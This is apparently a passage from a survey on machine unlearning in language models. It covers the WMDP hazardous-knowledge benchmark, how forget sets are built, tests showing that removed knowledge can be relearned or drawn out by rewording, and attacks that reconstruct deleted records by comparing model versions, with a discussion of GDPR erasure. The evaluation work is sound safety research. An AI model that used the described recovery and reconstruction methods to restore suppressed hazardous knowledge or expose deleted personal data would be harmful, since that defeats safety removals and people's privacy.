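Developers cannot list everything that supports a hazardous skill, or ask a model about everything it might know or work out. In practice, they use a sample of documents to represent the topic during unlearning, then a sample of questions to test whether the knowledge remains. If either sample represents the hazardous knowledge poorly, a method can score well and still leave the hazard in place.

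### WMDP and the goal of guessing

The standard samples for hazardous knowledge come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark that Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and many co-authors published in 2024. Its biology test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They cover material close to the dangerous facts, so that researchers can publish the test safely. A model that fails the test probably lacks the dangerous facts too, unless the unlearning method removed only the neighbouring material.

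WMDP also supplies forget sets. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMDP's developers described the threat, then chose subfields and kinds of knowledge to cover, then picked relevant documents from good databases. They selected the documents by subject, whether or not a particular model had trained on them.

Each question has four options, so the usual goal is an accuracy of 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

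k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 45 | 58 |
| Gradient difference | 27 | 28 | 43 |
| NPO | 27 | 30 | 44 |
| RMU | 29 | 27 | 55 |

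By the formula, the original model could answer about 52% of the biology questions without guessing, and after RMU it could answer about 5%. A model that guessed every answer would score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time, so the other two results cannot be distinguished from guessing on this test. However, gradient difference removed 45% of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU, whose questions also have four options, compared with 9% for RMU.

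A score of 25% is a questionable goal because a model that never learned the material might score higher. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, stayed nine or ten points above 25% when they could see the options. A method that lowers a model's score to 25% may therefore have disrupted the model's ability to rule out implausible answers, along with or instead of its knowledge of biology.

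RMU, which WMDP's developers introduced with the benchmark, shows how much depends on the choice of documents. In the notation of Atil and colleagues, slightly simplified, it minimises

Σ_forget ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ_retain ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where h(t) is the model's internal activity at token t, h₀(t) is the original model's activity there, u is a random direction, and c and α are numbers the developer sets. The first sum pushes the activity on forget documents towards something meaningless. The second keeps the activity on other text as it was. The formula contains no description of the hazard, so the method disturbs whatever the model represents in the same way as the forget documents.

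### Textbooks written to be forgotten

Having experts assemble a new forget set for every topic is slow, so Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write one given only the topic's name. The model divided the topic into 10 subfields and listed 20 points for each subfield at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. It then wrote five textbook-style chapters on each of the 800 points. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

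Zhu and colleagues tested the textbook on two models with three unlearning methods, alongside WMDP's documents and two simpler substitutes. Their overall score gives equal weight to the percentage fall in accuracy on hazardous questions and the percentage change on general tests. WMDP's documents scored higher than the textbook in nine of twelve comparisons, though three of those leads were under a point. They call the two comparable, which fits the cybersecurity results better than the biology ones. With RMU on Llama 3, for example, WMDP's documents cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the textbook cut it only to 49.2%. A plain list of key facts, also written by GPT-4o-mini, left it at 71.2%.

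In tests using multiple-choice questions about the Harry Potter novels, a synthetic textbook about the novels consistently outperformed excerpts from them. A textbook states facts that a novel spreads over many pages of dialogue and description, so it may be a better sample of the knowledge despite being less representative of the text.

GPT-4o-mini wrote these textbooks after the models had finished training. Data removal would therefore require no change, because a model trained without the textbooks is the original model. Using a forget set of documents the model was never trained on makes sense only when the goal is to remove knowledge.

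A poorly chosen forget set can badly damage a model's unrelated abilities. Zhu and colleagues also tried a cybersecurity forget set that other researchers had scraped from relevant sources and filtered by simple rules. RMU with this set cut Llama 3's accuracy in school mathematics from 75.3% to 1.8%. Accuracy fell only to 71.5% when they used the synthetic textbook instead.

### What a partial sample leaves behind

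Suppose an attacker mislabels 1,000 training images and the developer finds 300 of them. A model retrained without the 300 still learns from the other 700, which may be enough to teach it the same mistake. In that case, removing the 300 perfectly would not correct the model. The experiments on corrupted data that Triantafillou and colleagues cite were of this kind.

A forget set can also miss other ways of wording the same answer. A model's probabilities for all possible answers add up to one, so lowering one raises others. Suppose a model gives 60% to the exact sentence in the forget set, 30% to rewordings of it, and 10% to everything else. If unlearning reduces the exact sentence to zero and the rest keep their proportions, the model will still reveal the fact 75% of the time through rewordings.

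Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. They sampled answers from a Llama model about TOFU's invented authors and tracked each answer's probability during unlearning. As the target answers became less likely, the most likely alternatives, which were also the closest in meaning, at first became more likely. Under gradient ascent, these alternatives later became unlikely too, as the model's language broke down in general, but under NPO they stayed likely.

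In one case, the original model answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with the new answer was only 0.20, so both measures indicated successful unlearning even though the model still revealed which language she writes in. This was not an isolated failure, since a language model acting as judge found that NPO's answers were generally much closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained model's were.

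Li and colleagues' remedy is to sample the answers the model is most confident about and add them to the forget set. On Zephyr, this lowered the hazardous biology score to 26% and left the general knowledge score at 54%. That was about as good as RMU on this test, and the improvement over NPO was larger. The approach depends on the model's confident answers being about the forbidden subject. If the model already answers a question wrongly, unlearning its confident answer removes something other than the hazardous knowledge.

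The wording of the question matters too. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares nine kinds of English rewording after unlearning with SimNPO. It reports that versions with a modal verb, such as "can" or "must", made the correct answer more likely than other versions of the same question did 67.6% of the time. For changes in word order, the figure was 41.7%. Modal verbs had an even bigger advantage before unlearning, so these figures show that how easily the answer can be drawn out depends on wording, but they don't measure how much knowledge remains.

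### How many documents to delete, and which

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, work out how much of an unwanted kind of data a developer has to delete before what remains no longer reflects it. They treat the unwanted data as samples from one probability distribution, p₁, and the data worth keeping as samples from another, p₂. The edited dataset has a distribution p, which should satisfy

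removal: KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α

preservation: KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse p predicts data from another distribution than that distribution itself does. The edited dataset should predict the unwanted data poorly and the rest well. This ε is unrelated to the ε in certified removal.

If all the distributions are bell curves of the same width, KL is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. The smallest possible ε for a given α is then

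ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)

If the centres of p₁ and p₂ are two standard deviations apart, KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) is 2. Deleting all the unwanted data leaves p₂, which gives α = 2 and ε = 0. p would have to move one standard deviation beyond p₂ to reach α = 4.5, and this would raise ε to 0.5.

If the centres are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, deleting every unwanted example achieves an α of only 0.02, because the wanted data already predict the unwanted data almost perfectly. Text does not follow a bell curve, but dual-use biology has the same difficulty. The more closely legitimate papers resemble hazardous ones, the less a developer gains by deleting the hazardous ones, and removing anything further means losing legitimate knowledge.

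Allouah and colleagues compare two ways of choosing what to delete. Random deletion takes unwanted examples in any order. Selective deletion starts with those least like the wanted data, which for bell curves means those furthest from the centre of p₂. Leaving out constants, and assuming that p₁ and p₂ are similar, the number of the n₁ unwanted examples to delete for a given ε is

random: n₁(1 − √ε)

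selective: n₁(1 − ε^(1/4))

The formulas for removal are the same with 1 − α in place of ε. Roughly, if a share r of the unwanted examples remains, they shift the centre of the data towards p₁ by an amount proportional to r, and the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that shift. Selective deletion also leaves only examples close to the centre of p₂, which reduces the shift by another factor of about r, so the divergence is proportional to r⁴ instead of r². For ε = 1/16, random deletion has to remove 75% of the unwanted examples and selective deletion 50%.

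Allouah and colleagues measured how much of the unwanted data they had to delete to halve its original effect on, for example, a classifier's ability to detect toxic comments or its accuracy on photographs of cats.

| Unwanted data | Deleted at random | Deleted selectively | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve close to the wanted one | 65% | 18% | 72% |
| Bell curve far from the wanted one | 65% | 50% | 23% |
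| Toxic comments | 100% | 85% | 15% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% | 38% |

On real data, selective removal requires only modestly fewer deletions than random removal, and even this difference is somewhat overstated because the selective figures use the best selection rule for each dataset. The random figures are more relevant to partial forget sets. If a developer found a random half of the toxic comments and retrained perfectly without them, the classifier would still have more than half of its original ability to detect toxic comments.

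Selective deletion may also be poorly suited to hazardous knowledge, because it leaves in place the unwanted documents that most resemble ordinary ones. These could include a plainly written laboratory guide.

### Testing for knowledge that is only hidden

When researchers have no retrained model to compare against, they often test an unlearned model by training it a little further to see whether the knowledge returns. Sondej and colleagues found that almost all the methods they tried raised the model's error on the forget set, but that relearning typically reversed the increase immediately.

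Such a result is ambiguous if the further training uses material that the test covers, because the model may have either kept the facts or learned them again.

A test by Deeb and Roger (2024), which Sondej and colleagues describe, separates these explanations. The tester trains the unlearned model on some of the facts it is supposed to have lost, then asks about others that don't overlap with them. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the birthdays of 200 unrelated people, and a tester then teaches it 100 of them again. The other 100 can't be inferred from these, so if the model's accuracy on the other 100 rises from almost nothing to 70%, those birthdays must still have been in its parameters after unlearning.

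This works only if the facts are independent of one another. With the invented family in the previous section, a model could deduce an untaught relationship from the ones it had just relearned, and many facts in biology are connected this way. Further training could also make the model better at the test's format. A fair version would give the same training to a model that never knew the facts and count only the difference. Even then, it is easier to show that knowledge survived than that it is gone, since a different kind of training might still recover it.

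Sondej and colleagues designed their method, MUDMAN, to make unlearning last. It trains a copy of the model to regain the unwanted ability, then uses that copy to choose which parameters to change in the original. It changes a parameter only if the change should not harm performance on retained data. They report that it outperformed an earlier method, TAR, by 40%. They used models with at most about one billion parameters and tested recovery only by further training on the forget set. They acknowledge that Deeb and Roger's test would be needed to tell whether MUDMAN removes abilities or only makes them harder to recover.

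Many other measures use only the forget set. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Erasure Illusion* that this overstates success. Someone who wants a novel removed may also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it. To check the measures, they generate sentences that look unlike the forget set but that a model could learn from it. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set and find sentences that become more probable. They then rephrase these sentences until the model represents them very differently from the forget set, and keep those that are still fluent and that fine-tuning still makes sufficiently more probable.

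Researchers used NPO and RMU to remove a fantasy novel, toxic comments or WMDP's biology documents from three models, and scored the 18 resulting models with seven common measures. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores for the new sentences and the forget set differed by more than half a standard deviation. In 68 of those 77, the new sentences looked less thoroughly forgotten. This pattern was far more common for the novel, appearing in 38 of 42 comparisons, than for biology, where it appeared in 15 of 42 and another 7 showed the opposite.

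The unlearning methods may be at fault rather than the measures, but Jia and colleagues argue that a measure used for copyright or safety should reflect the worst result on related text, whatever the cause. This is reasonable, but the gap between scores on the forget set and on related text is hard to interpret. A model never trained on the novel might also find some of the new sentences fairly probable. Llama 3 was such a model before the researchers fine-tuned it, because the novel came out after its pretraining data ended, but their comparison uses only the unlearned models' scores. Their results show that a good score on the forget set often fails to carry over to related text, but they don't show that the knowledge targeted for removal survived.

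They also point out that a developer could abuse the inconsistency by reporting scores only for favourable sentences. Outsiders would struggle to detect this if the forget set were too dangerous to publish, as one about biological weapons might be.

### Removing too much

General scores can hide damage to the subjects nearest the target. When Zhu and colleagues used WMDP's cybersecurity documents to apply a form of circuit breaking to a Mistral model, its MMLU average fell only from 59.6% to 55.4%, but its computer security score fell from 66% to 26%, which is close to guessing. With the same documents, RMU left that score at 64%.

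Kale and Harris (2026) object in *ConceptGuard* that benchmarks such as WMDP test harmful questions and general ability separately, so they don't show whether a model can still use a dual-use concept for good purposes. *ConceptGuard* contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 concepts, such as encryption and disinformation. A pair on social engineering, for instance, might match a request for help tricking an employee with a request for help training staff to notice the trick. A model's separation score is the helpfulness of its answers to the benign examples minus the harmfulness of its answers to the harmful ones.

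Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both kinds of example and then tried to unlearn the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both kinds | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then unlearned with SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
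| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on benign examples and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on benign examples only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers and most of the helpful ones. RMU kept more of the helpful answers but achieved half the separation of the model that had never trained on the harmful examples. In the Qwen family, RMU's separation rose with model size, from 0.26 at three billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. Using a smaller share of the forget set made little difference. Results depended more on the concept than on the method, and the concepts that separated well differed between models. "Automation" was among the best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model and among the worst for all four on Llama.

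The benchmark leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so it provides little evidence about the most severe hazards. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful examples and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so a model might partly tell them apart by style.

*ConceptGuard* also probably measures how readily a model gives harmful answers more than what knowledge it contains. Llama gave few harmful answers before fine-tuning, although a model of that size presumably contained a good deal of information about fraud and disinformation. If a harmful and a benign answer draw on the same fact, a model that gives only the benign one still contains the fact. Separating uses by context is then a form of output suppression, even when the developer does so by changing parameters. A safety team may want this result, but achieving it would not remove the knowledge.

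Atil and colleagues found that toxic language needs a different training objective from dangerous knowledge, which fits this distinction. For knowledge, they push the model's activity on the forget documents towards a random direction, as RMU does. For toxicity, they find the direction in each layer that best separates toxic from non-toxic text, then train the model so that its activity on toxic text has no component along that direction. The direction changes from layer to layer, so they intervene in nine layers.

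They score each result by multiplying forgetting by retained general knowledge, both adjusted so that guessing on a multiple-choice test counts as having no knowledge. On Llama 3.1, the toxicity objective raised the score from 0.34 to 0.43, while RMU lowered it to 0.33. Their objective for dangerous knowledge gave the best score on the other three models but 0.00 on Llama. Under this formula, that means the model's general knowledge had fallen to about the level of guessing.

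## How unlearning can reveal what was removed

Most tests of unlearning examine only the finished model. But a developer who removes data after releasing a model has published two versions, and the difference between them depends on what was removed. Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of its ten employees, £40,000. One employee then withdraws their data, and the firm publishes a new average of £38,000 for the other nine. Anyone can work out that the employee who withdrew earns £400,000 − £342,000 = £58,000. Neither average reveals this on its own, and the firm did nothing wrong, since the second average is exactly what it would have been if that employee had never taken part.

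A certificate of removal does not protect against this comparison, since retraining from scratch satisfies it perfectly.

### Recovering a deleted record from a linear model

In linear regression, the prediction for an example with features x and correct answer y is w · x, where w holds the weights. Training chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Let w⁺ be the original weights and w⁻ the weights after someone deletes the example (x, y) and retrains. At each minimum the slope is zero, which gives

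C w⁺ = Σ xᵢyᵢ

(C − xxᵀ) w⁻ = Σ xᵢyᵢ − xy

where C = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI and the sums cover the original data. Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives

w⁺ − w⁻ = (y − w⁻ · x) C⁻¹x

The part in brackets is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted example. Multiplying the change in weights by C therefore gives the deleted example's features in the right proportions. Apart from the penalty λ, C is the number of examples times the data's second-moment matrix, which describes how large the features tend to be and how they vary together. An observer can estimate this matrix without the training data by using a sample of other people from the same population.

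Suppose a hospital predicts the length of a patient's stay from one blood reading. Three patients with readings of −1, 0 and 1 stayed for one, two and three days, and a fourth with a reading of 2 stayed for nine. The fitted formula is 2.5 + 2.5 × reading. After the fourth patient withdraws, it becomes 2 + 1 × reading, so the weights fell by (0.5, 1.5). C has rows (4, 2) and (2, 6), and multiplying it by this change gives (5, 10). The first feature is always 1, because it stands for the constant in the formula, so dividing by 5 gives the deleted patient's features, (1, 2). The 5 is the new formula's error for that patient. The formula predicts four days for a reading of 2, so the patient stayed for nine.

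If the retrained model already predicts the deleted example perfectly, the weights do not change and the observer learns nothing from them. Unusual records are therefore the most exposed. Deleting several records at once gives some protection, because the observer then recovers only a weighted sum of their features.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tested such reconstruction in practice. They assumed an attacker who has the parameters of both models and samples from the same population, but none of the training data. In each test they deleted one record and retrained from scratch, so a faulty unlearning method could not explain the results. For models that predicted income from American survey data, the reconstructions were almost perfect, even though the attack ignored the penalty and estimated the matrix from other people's records.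 A standard membership attack on just one of these models did little better than guessing, which suggests that the models were fairly safe before the deletion.

Other models have no exact formula for the change, so Bertran and colleagues approximated it with a Newton step, the calculation that Guo and colleagues use to remove an example. The reconstructions were less accurate but often still close to the deleted record. Bertran and colleagues also reconstructed recognisable images, though from weak classifiers that correctly classified only 40% to 50% of new images on one dataset. All the classifiers had a single trained layer, some on top of fixed features, so the results apply most directly to systems that retrain only a last layer, like Guo and colleagues' photograph classifier. Two large networks trained separately would differ in most of their parameters by chance, so subtracting one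 set of parameters from the other would be much less informative. Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy as a protection.

### Membership inference from two versions

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can still compare versions of the model. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the probabilities that a classifier assigned to each possible label before and after a deletion. The attacker has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the original model on it and then removed it. In the main tests, the researchers trained each original model on 5,000 examples, then deleted one and retrained from scratch.

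The table gives the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

| Model and data | Original version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, accident records | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Decision tree, income records | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, income records | 0.505 | 0.600 |
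| Five-layer network, income records | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| DenseNet, small photographs | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| ResNet50, small photographs | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

Decision trees were the most vulnerable models in these tests. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because deleting one example can change a tree's structure. The attack barely worked on two of the neural networks. Results for the same kind of model also varied with the data, from 0.538 to 0.983 for logistic regression. The risk to a particular system is therefore hard to predict without testing it.

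The attacker trains imitation models to learn what a deletion looks like. The imitations did not need to match the target model closely. With decision trees and logistic regression, the attack's AUC stayed above 0.92 even when the imitations used a different dataset and a different type of model. Publishing only the predicted label or using differential privacy prevented the attack, but publishing only the most likely label's probability did not.

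The original models were small, so one record in 5,000 could have a noticeable effect. A single record would usually matter far less to a large language model.

### Extracting deleted text from language models

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tried to recover deleted text. They fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the data removed. They call this exact unlearning, although it repeats only the fine-tuning, not the pretraining.

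The attacker has either the parameters of both versions of the model or their next-token probabilities, and knows the beginning of each deleted passage, usually the first half. If the old version gives a continuation a higher probability than the new version does, that continuation is more likely to come from the deleted text. The attack amplifies this difference to reconstruct the rest of the passage. The table shows the percentage of continuations it recovered in full.

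| Data and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News articles, Llama | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU's fictional authors, Phi | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU's fictional authors, Llama | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Biology papers, Phi | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Biology papers, Llama | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Artificial medical records | 0 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

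Much of the leakage came from the original model. Someone who had saved the original fine-tuned Llama could already recover 38.4% of the news passages, and the release of the new version added 5.4 percentage points. For Phi, the new version more than doubled the recovery rate. The gain from the new version was smaller when the original model had trained on the data for longer and memorised more of it. The size of the forget set made relatively little difference.

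Attackers who had only the new version of the model could recover almost nothing from it. Whether unlearning helps or harms the person whose data was removed therefore depends on who kept the old model. Someone who downloaded openly released parameters can keep them indefinitely. If the model runs behind an online service, an attacker would need to have saved the right probabilities before the deletion. The 2024 survey *Machine Unlearning* notes that access to both versions is sometimes impractical.

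The medical test used patient notes invented by another language model. The attacker might know a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit, which is more realistic than starting with half of a news article. But all the experiments used small datasets that the models had just trained on two or three times, so the results may not carry over to documents from a long pretraining run.

Wu and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to mix unrelated text into the second round of fine-tuning, which makes the difference between versions less specific to the deleted passages. Adding ten times as much text as they had removed more than doubled the computation needed for training but reduced extraction only slightly. The second defence was to add random noise to the training updates. Enough noise reduced extraction to roughly the level possible with the old version alone, but the model then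 did barely better on the remaining data than it had before any fine-tuning. They recommend that tests of unlearning include attackers who hold earlier versions of the model.

### Traces in a single model

An outsider who has only the unlearned model may be able to tell that it was altered. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) applied RMU and NPO to four models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters, using the hazardous biology and cybersecurity material in WMDP. They trained a detector on replies from the original and unlearned versions, half of them to hazardous questions and half to MMLU questions, then tested it on replies to new prompts, including ordinary conversation. The percentages below show its accuracy after RMU when it was given only the text of a reply. Guessing would score 50%.

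| Model | Hazardous questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| Yi, 34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

After RMU, the detector scored 91% on hazardous questions but only 54% on general knowledge for Zephyr, the smallest model. After NPO, it scored 99% to 100% on Zephyr with every kind of prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the methods' designs, since NPO also damages replies to unrelated prompts, while RMU mostly affects replies to prompts close to the forget documents. The RMU version of Yi answered a question about a biological attack with a string of disconnected words but answered a question about data analysis coherently.

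A detector that used the model's internal activity just before the model produced each word was nearly perfect even after RMU. Reading that activity requires access to the model's parameters or something close to it, which anyone has when a developer publishes them.

Most of these tests favour the detector, because it was trained on data from both versions of the model it was judging. Training the detector on one model and applying it to another is a fairer test of what an outsider could do. When detectors were given the internal activity of models unlearned with RMU, those trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi scored between 75% and 99% on the other models. One trained on Llama scored 49% to 58%, close to guessing. Even this test used the same unlearning method and the same topic for every model. A detector trained only to separate original models from unlearned ones might also flag models that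 have had other kinds of further training.

The detector identified whether a model had undergone unlearning, but not what the developer had removed. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to tell whether a prompt was about the removed topic, using signs such as how confidently the unlearned model chose its words. They were right more than 70% of the time when half the prompts were about that topic. They had calibrated the test with examples from one unlearned model, where they already knew which prompts were about the removed topic.

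### Deletions that expose other people

Removing one person's data can make another person's easier to detect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures and measured how easily a membership attack could identify each one as training data. The most exposed pictures were mostly odd or mislabelled. When they deleted the 5,000 most exposed and retrained, some of the remaining pictures became easier to identify.

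Before the deletion, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of the training pictures at a threshold where it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of pictures from outside the training set. Almost all of the pictures it identified were among the 5,000, and its rate for the other 45,000 was 0.1%. Deleting the 5,000 should therefore have cut its success rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but after retraining it identified 0.6% of the remaining pictures. Deleting the pictures that were easiest to identify had made others easier to identify, hence the comparison with an onion, where removing one layer exposes the next.

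The researchers ruled out several explanations for the effect. Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores, so noise was not the cause. Deleting 5,000 random pictures did not produce the effect, so the smaller dataset was not the cause either. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicates.

Their explanation is that a few similar but even more unusual pictures partly hide an unusual one. They took the ten pictures without duplicates whose exposure had risen most. The attack's average accuracy on these rose from 71% to 90% after the 5,000 deletions. Deleting just the 25 most influential pictures for each target raised it to 82%. Doing the same for ten randomly chosen pictures raised it only from 67% to 71%, so most people's data would probably be little affected.

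Suppose ten patients with a rare condition contribute records and nine of them withdraw. The tenth may then be the only example of that condition, and so much easier to detect. Even perfect retraining without the nine would not prevent this, because the exposure comes from the data that remain. Likewise, if a developer skips a deletion because a membership test found no trace of the record, a later test may find one after other people withdraw. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker could request deletions that expose a chosen person. They tested only image classifiers, so it remains unclear how strong the effect is in language models.

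### Requests that depend on the published model

People may ask for their data to be deleted because of what a model reveals about them. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) gives the example of researchers demonstrating a privacy attack on a minority group, whose members then request deletion. Because these requests depend on the published model, some guarantees of exact removal fail.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows how this happens with SISA, which trains a separate model on each shard of the data. Suppose every training example appears twice and the developer divides the data at random into three shards. Each shard's model looks up the label of any example it holds and gives no label for the rest. The system then takes a majority vote, so it gets an example right if the example's two copies are in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time.

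Now everyone whose example the system gets right withdraws it. The remaining examples all have both copies in the same shard, so the system gets every one of them wrong. If the developer had retrained from scratch, a new random division would again have put about two-thirds of the pairs in different shards. The developer followed SISA exactly, but the result no longer resembles a retrained system, because the withdrawals depended on the old division, which SISA keeps.

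The researchers found the same weakness in neural networks trained on three image datasets. They guessed which shard held each image from how confidently each shard's model classified it, then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. Afterwards, the models for those shards were less accurate than the others more often than they would be after full retraining. Adding modest noise during training hid this difference and reduced accuracy only slightly, but the noise was too small for their proof to apply. Methods that use no randomness, or that draw their random noise after each request arrives, already withstand deletion requests like these.

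Handling deletion requests in one batch can also leave people unable to object to what the final model reveals. In an example from *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a company processes all its requests and publishes the final model, which then reproduces Bob's personal information. Bob has no further chance to object, whereas Alice, whose company handles requests one after another, can react to the effects of other people's deletions. Large batches make it harder to recover any single record by comparing model versions, so a company may have to choose between reducing that risk and giving people like Bob another chance to object.

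### Private removals and public hazards

The fact that a developer removed someone's record can itself be private. If a model was trained only on records of patients with a certain disease, finding Susan's record among them reveals her diagnosis. Finding that the record was later removed also suggests that she asked for its removal. The experiments on two versions of a model provide direct evidence of this risk, at least for small models and recently learned text.

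Outsiders already know that hazardous biology is a target for removal, and anyone can read the WMDP questions. But a gap in one model's knowledge, or a difference between two models, could show which details a developer considered dangerous. If a model discusses most of virology fluently but produces nonsense about one laboratory technique, somebody looking for dangerous methods might take that as a hint, especially if the previous version explained the technique well.

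Much less evidence supports this concern. The most relevant result is the 70% accuracy in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, but that test started with examples of the removed topic, so it doesn't show that someone could discover an unknown topic by searching a model for gaps. The biology papers in *Breaking the Gold Standard* came from the part of WMDP meant for general biology, and the attacker had half of each sentence. Those results suggest that comparing model versions can recover technical text, but someone who already has half of a sentence from a published paper could probably find the paper.

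How useful such a hint is also depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. After output suppression, an attacker who detects unlearning has good reason to try to recover the knowledge. A model trained on filtered data contains less knowledge to recover, although the gap may still be noticeable. If the developer filters the data before releasing any version, outsiders also have no earlier model to compare with. A safety team can often plan to filter this early, but people usually ask a company to remove their data only after it has trained and released a model.

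## What privacy and copyright law expect of deletion

People who ask a company to delete something from a model usually rely on privacy law or copyright. Privacy law covers information about a person, whatever its wording, while copyright covers the wording, picture or music itself, so the same document can lead to different demands. Neither defines deletion by comparison with a retrained model.

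### The right to erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have a company erase their personal data, but only on certain grounds, such as that the company no longer needs the data or had no legal basis for using it. The company can refuse if it needs the data for purposes such as freedom of expression, a legal claim, or research that erasure would seriously impair. A politician could not normally use Article 17 to remove accurate reports of her votes from a newspaper's archive.

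The right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention AI models. It applies to a model's parameters only if they are personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models store no personal data, and that people therefore have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. California's privacy law has taken the opposite view since January 2025, recognising that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it.

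The Irish regulator put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, and told it that those authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lets regulators decide case by case. The board accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce that data.

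A model can count as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the probability that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant. The probability that the data could appear in reply to a query, whether or not the user was looking for them, must also be insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and any other information an attacker may have. A published model may therefore have to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a firm's employees can access.

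This standard differs from data removal because it concerns what people can get out of a model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on Susan's record with strong differential privacy. If nobody can learn anything about her from the model, it could pass without any unlearning, even though her record had a small influence on it. A model that exactly matches its retrained reference could fail if other copies of Susan's number remained in the data. Filtering the model's answers would not be enough to pass, because the EDPB tells regulators to consider direct access to the model, which lets an attacker bypass the filter.

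The difference matters most when a company trains a model on personal data unlawfully and then anonymises the model. The board considers that if the model's later operation involves no personal data, the GDPR would not apply to it and the earlier breach should not make it unlawful. Regulators could still penalise the original training, but the company could keep whatever general ability the model gained from the data, which data removal would have taken away.

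The board's opinion lists unlearning as a possible safeguard. A company can sometimes use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's interests and rights do not override, and safeguards can count in the company's favour when these are weighed. The board's examples include output filters, training methods that attempt to remove or suppress personal data, and a way for people to report that a model has memorised their data so that the company can try unlearning. The board warns against confusing such safeguards with what the regulation already requires. The opinion therefore encourages both removal and suppression, but doesn't establish that either would satisfy an erasure request.

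To carry out a request, a developer also has to decide which data belongs to the person. Bogen and colleagues consider someone who wants her pictures removed from an image generator's training data. The developer could delete only the pictures of her alone, or also family photographs, or even pictures where she appears in the background. The last option removes the most of her data, but also removes pictures of people who never asked for deletion.

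### Search engines and chatbots

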